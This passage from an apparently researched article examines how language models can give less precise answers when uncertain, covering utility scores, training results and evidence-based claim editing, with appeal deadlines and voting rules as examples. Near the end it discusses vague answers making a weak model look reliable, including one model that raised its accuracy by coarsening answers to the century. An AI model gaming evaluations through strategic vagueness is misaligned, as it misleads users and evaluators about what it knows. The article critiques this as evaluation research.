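To score the answers, they use a utility formula that gives nothing for abstaining, subtracts 1 for any error and rewards a correct answer according to how much it narrows down the possibilities:

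$$G(\ell) = \frac{\log\left(\Omega^{\text{prior}}/\Omega(\ell)\right)}{\log\left(\Omega^{\text{prior}}/\Omega^{\star}\right)}$$

For dates, $\Omega^{\text{prior}}$ is 1,000 years, a model's assumed starting range. $\Omega(\ell)$ is the width of the answer in years, and $\Omega^{\star}$ is the width of the finest answer, 1/365 of a year. An answer that gives the correct day scores 1, and one that gives only the correct year scores $\log 1{,}000 / \log 365{,}000$, or about 0.54.

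If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected utility is $pG - (1-p)$. The probabilities below are illustrative:

| Answer | Reward if right | Chance of being right | Expected utility | Chance needed to beat abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 30% | −0.40 | 50% |
| Month | 0.73 | 50% | −0.13 | 58% |
| Year | 0.54 | 95% | 0.46 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 99% | 0.35 | 74% |

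The year is the best answer here. The model should give the exact day only if the day is more than about 73% likely to be right. The last column shows that a less precise answer must be more likely to be right to be worth giving, because a correct one earns less while the penalty for a wrong one is the same.

Ellinger and Groh compared each model before and after training. They also tried cutting every answer from the untrained model to one fixed level, such as the year, choosing whichever level scored best on the test. The table gives average utility multiplied by 100:

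| Model | Dates, before | Dates, after | Dates, fixed level | Places, before | Places, after | Places, fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | −34.1 | 9.5 | −7.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 | −12.0 | 4.8 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 | −19.3 | 12.5 | −7.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 | 19.2 | 16.5 | 19.2 |

Training helped the three smaller models on both kinds of question. For Ministral and Qwen, it also clearly beat the fixed level on dates, so they had learned something about when to be precise. Ministral gained mainly by making fewer errors. Its error rate, which is the difference between Ellinger and Groh's utility scores with and without the penalty, fell from 61% to 10% on dates and from 56% to 6% on places. But after training, Ministral gave no answer to about 62% of the place questions, so much of its improvement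 there came from abstaining.

Gemma, the largest model, did worse than the fixed level on both kinds of question. One likely reason is that it often gave the same wrong answer across samples, and coarsening based on agreement can't correct an error that the model makes every time. For example, all 20 samples put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898 instead of 1893. Before training, the model gave a wrong day in 1898. Afterwards it answered "1898", which is less specific but still wrong.

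The share of correct answers rose for all four models on kinds of question left out of the training, such as who wrote a book. But under a rule that prefers abstaining to being wrong, Gemma's original answers still did better overall than its answers after training. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons where the original answer was better, training had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. A developer who trains a model to give partial answers should therefore check that it still abstains when it can't give even a partial answer correctly.

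### Precision that depends on evidence or on the user

A chatbot that searches before answering can check its claims against the documents it finds instead of relying on its own confidence. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for agents, which retrieve documents, use tools and pass results to other software. In the paper's example, the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but doesn't support the year in the draft, so the system removes the year and keeps the city.

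For each claim, the system has three choices: keep it, replace it with one coarser version, or omit it. A scoring program estimates how well the evidence supports each version, and a separate set of examples sets the thresholds. In the evaluation, a supported claim earns 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in its coarser form. An omitted claim earns nothing, and an unsupported one loses a point. Huang and colleagues edited GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 questions in four ways:

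| Treatment | Claims kept, of 11,705 | Supported | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Withhold doubtful answers entirely | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Keep, coarsen or omit each claim | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |

Editing single claims worked much better than withholding whole answers. But coarsening claims added little benefit beyond deleting them, and the figures suggest that the system coarsened only about 260 claims, roughly 2% of the total, so the test is stronger evidence for working claim by claim than for coarser wording. Working claim by claim also lets an agent respond to a doubtful claim by searching again or asking a person to review it. For a deadline, another search would usually be more useful than a vaguer sentence.

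*Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose how reliable an answer should be, for example by asking for a biography in which at least 90% of the facts are correct. To train a model for this, the researchers took its ordinary answers and deleted the facts it was least confident in, rather than making them less specific, until the rest met the target.

The trained model, based on the 2023 model Mistral-7B, still missed its targets most of the time. It met the 80% target in 18.7% of biographies, the 90% target in 12.6% and the 100% target in 23.6%. Without such training or instruction, the model met them in 15.9%, 5.5% and 0% of biographies. Because a fully correct biography also meets the 80% target, a user who wanted 80% would have done better to ask for 100%.

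An accuracy target for the whole answer also does little to ensure that a deadline is right. An answer with ten facts can be 90% correct and still give the wrong filing date. A user who needs one detail to be right needs a standard that applies to that detail.

### Why deadlines are hard to make coarser

These papers hardly cover procedural details, and their methods depend on conflicting answers agreeing at a less precise level, which deadlines often don't. Two conflicting birth dates may still agree on the year. Appeal periods of 30 and 60 days share only something like "a month or more", which is false if the real limit is 21 days.

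Turning the periods into dates doesn't help much. Suppose the housing office's letter is dated March 3, 2026, and a model gives the last day to appeal as April 2 in eight of 20 answers, May 2 in six, June 1 in four and March 17 in two. The year is the most precise of Ellinger and Groh's training levels on which at least 16 answers agree. The model would learn to say that the appeal is due in 2026, which is true and scores 0.54 but doesn't help the tenant decide when to send it.

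Other coarse answers can do real harm. If the limit is 21 days and a tenant uses all the time an answer seems to allow, the results are:

| Answer | Is it true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | No | 9 days late |
| "About a month" | Not really | About 9 days late |
| "Between two and four weeks" | Yes | Up to 7 days late |
| "No more than 90 days" | Yes | Up to 69 days late |
| "At least two weeks" | Yes | On time |

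An approximate figure must be true and also err in the safe direction. A deadline should err early, and a fee should err high, since someone who brings too much money can still pay. An income limit for a benefit has no safe direction, because people who qualify may not apply if the figure is too low, and people who don't qualify will apply if it is too high.

A rough deadline that errs on the early side, such as "two weeks," is less dangerous than an invented exact one, but it is still a guess. The model bases it on what it knows about appeal periods in general, and the office handling the appeal could allow only ten days.

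The scores used in these papers don't reflect how much a detail matters to the person asking. Suppose half of 10,000 offices allow 30 days to appeal. "Allows 30 days" contains only 0.075 units of information by Goren and colleagues' measure, because it is true of so many offices. An editing system could delete that detail from a long answer with almost no loss of coverage, even if it was all the user wanted to know.

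For some rules, a less specific answer would avoid the error. "An absentee voter in Minnesota needs a witness" is true under both the old and the current rules. But if a model learned the old rule well, neither its confidence nor repeated sampling would reveal that its more specific answer was wrong. The less specific answer would also omit that any adult US citizen can be the witness, so a voter who knew no other voters in the state might still worry about finding one.

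### When leaving something out misleads

Omissions can do as much damage as errors, and de la Fuente and colleagues found many omissions in answers about voting. "Yes, you can vote by mail in Utah" is true but general, and a voter who relies on it may not know to write the four digits on the ballot. A system that deletes every doubtful claim could produce more answers like this.

Deleting one claim can also change what another seems to mean. In an example from Goren and colleagues, a model wrote that the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, had raised $115 million in eight weeks and another $2.8 million during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90, the revised text kept only the $2.8 million. A reader would take that as the total, though it is about a fortieth of the original amount.

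The same could easily happen with a rule. If a chatbot has high confidence that voters can fix a mismatched signature but low confidence that the deadline differs for a missing one, removing the second claim makes the first seem to apply to every voter. Goren and colleagues found few such problems in ten biographies, where only four of 114 links between claims left the later claim unclear. But the parts of a procedural detail depend on each other, unlike the facts in a biography, which are often independent.

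However, some extra details should be left out. ISD (2026) quotes its researchers telling NBC News that chatbots go "beyond what they are searching for" and do so overconfidently. For voting rules, a reasonable test is whether omitting a detail could cause someone to lose their vote. By that test, an answer can omit the history of Utah's mail voting but should include the four digits.

### An answer that fits

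For a procedural question, the most suitable answer states what is known, identifies the uncertain detail and tells the user where to confirm it. If a chatbot had learned that the housing office accepts appeals but not how long it allows, it could write:

"You can appeal this decision. I don't know this office's time limit, but some offices allow only 14 days, so I suggest checking your decision letter or calling the office today. I'd also ask which date the limit runs from."

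Each sentence can be true even if the chatbot knows little about the office. "Some offices" also shows that 14 days is a general figure. A shorter answer such as "You have at least two weeks" would sound like information about this office.

A word like "probably" would be less helpful. Ellinger and Groh point out that "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show whether the day, month or year is in doubt. "You probably have 30 days from the date on the letter" has the same problem, because either the number of days or the starting event could be uncertain. It also gives the user a date to put in a calendar, with no instruction to check it.

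This kind of answer resembles ChatGPT's replies about polling places, which usually mentioned the state's official election website. States United's *Research Finds AI Connects Voters With Authoritative Election Information Less Than 50%* calls that site the best source of voting information, so an answer with an uncertain voting deadline should link to it directly.

Leaving out the number may also make people more likely to check. Readers rarely follow links when an answer seems complete, but someone without the number has to look for it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and some users might ask other chatbots until one gives them a number.

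Existing scoring methods wouldn't encourage a model to write this way. Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for it. GRANOLA needs a list of acceptable coarse answers, which for an appeal period would have to include safe limits as well as broader categories. Ellinger and Groh's formula can't score alternatives, so "either March 17 or April 2" loses a point even if one of the dates is right. They also note that the fixed penalty ignores context. The formula penalizes giving an appeal deadline that is a day late as much as misdating a chemist's birth.

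A better score for deadlines would count how many people who followed the answer would act in time and how many would give up needlessly. Without the second count, a chatbot could score well by telling everyone that the deadline is tomorrow.

### Can vagueness hide a weak model?

Accepting vaguer answers could make a poor system look reliable, because vague answers are hard to prove wrong. In Ellinger and Groh's results, the smallest model, LFM, got only 14% of dates right. Reducing its answers to the century raised its accuracy to 87%, although the model had learned nothing new. In another comparison, generic answers such as "an author" beat every model more often than they lost to it, both before and after training, because the rule for choosing a winner put avoiding errors first.

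Huang and colleagues raise the objection themselves, warning that their method could make weak systems seem trustworthy "through vagueness alone". They reply that developers should report how many of a system's claims have support, how much detail it keeps, and how much of that detail has support. A system that gained accuracy by becoming vague would have a low score for detail. This works for the LFM example, where the utility score was only 3.4 despite the 87% accuracy. It also works for the policy of withholding whole answers in their own test, where 98% of the remaining claims had support but the system kept only 63% of the detail.

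A score for detail protects people who compare test results better than it protects someone reading a single answer. A tenant who is told they have "a few weeks" to appeal doesn't see that score and may assume, as they would with a human clerk, that the chatbot has a rough idea of this office's rule. If the phrase is based only on what appeals are usually like, the tenant is still relying on a guess. Goren and colleagues recommend telling users when a system has made an answer less specific, checking sources, and having an expert review high-stakes answers. For a deadline, the simplest way to tell users is to say that the exact limit is missing.
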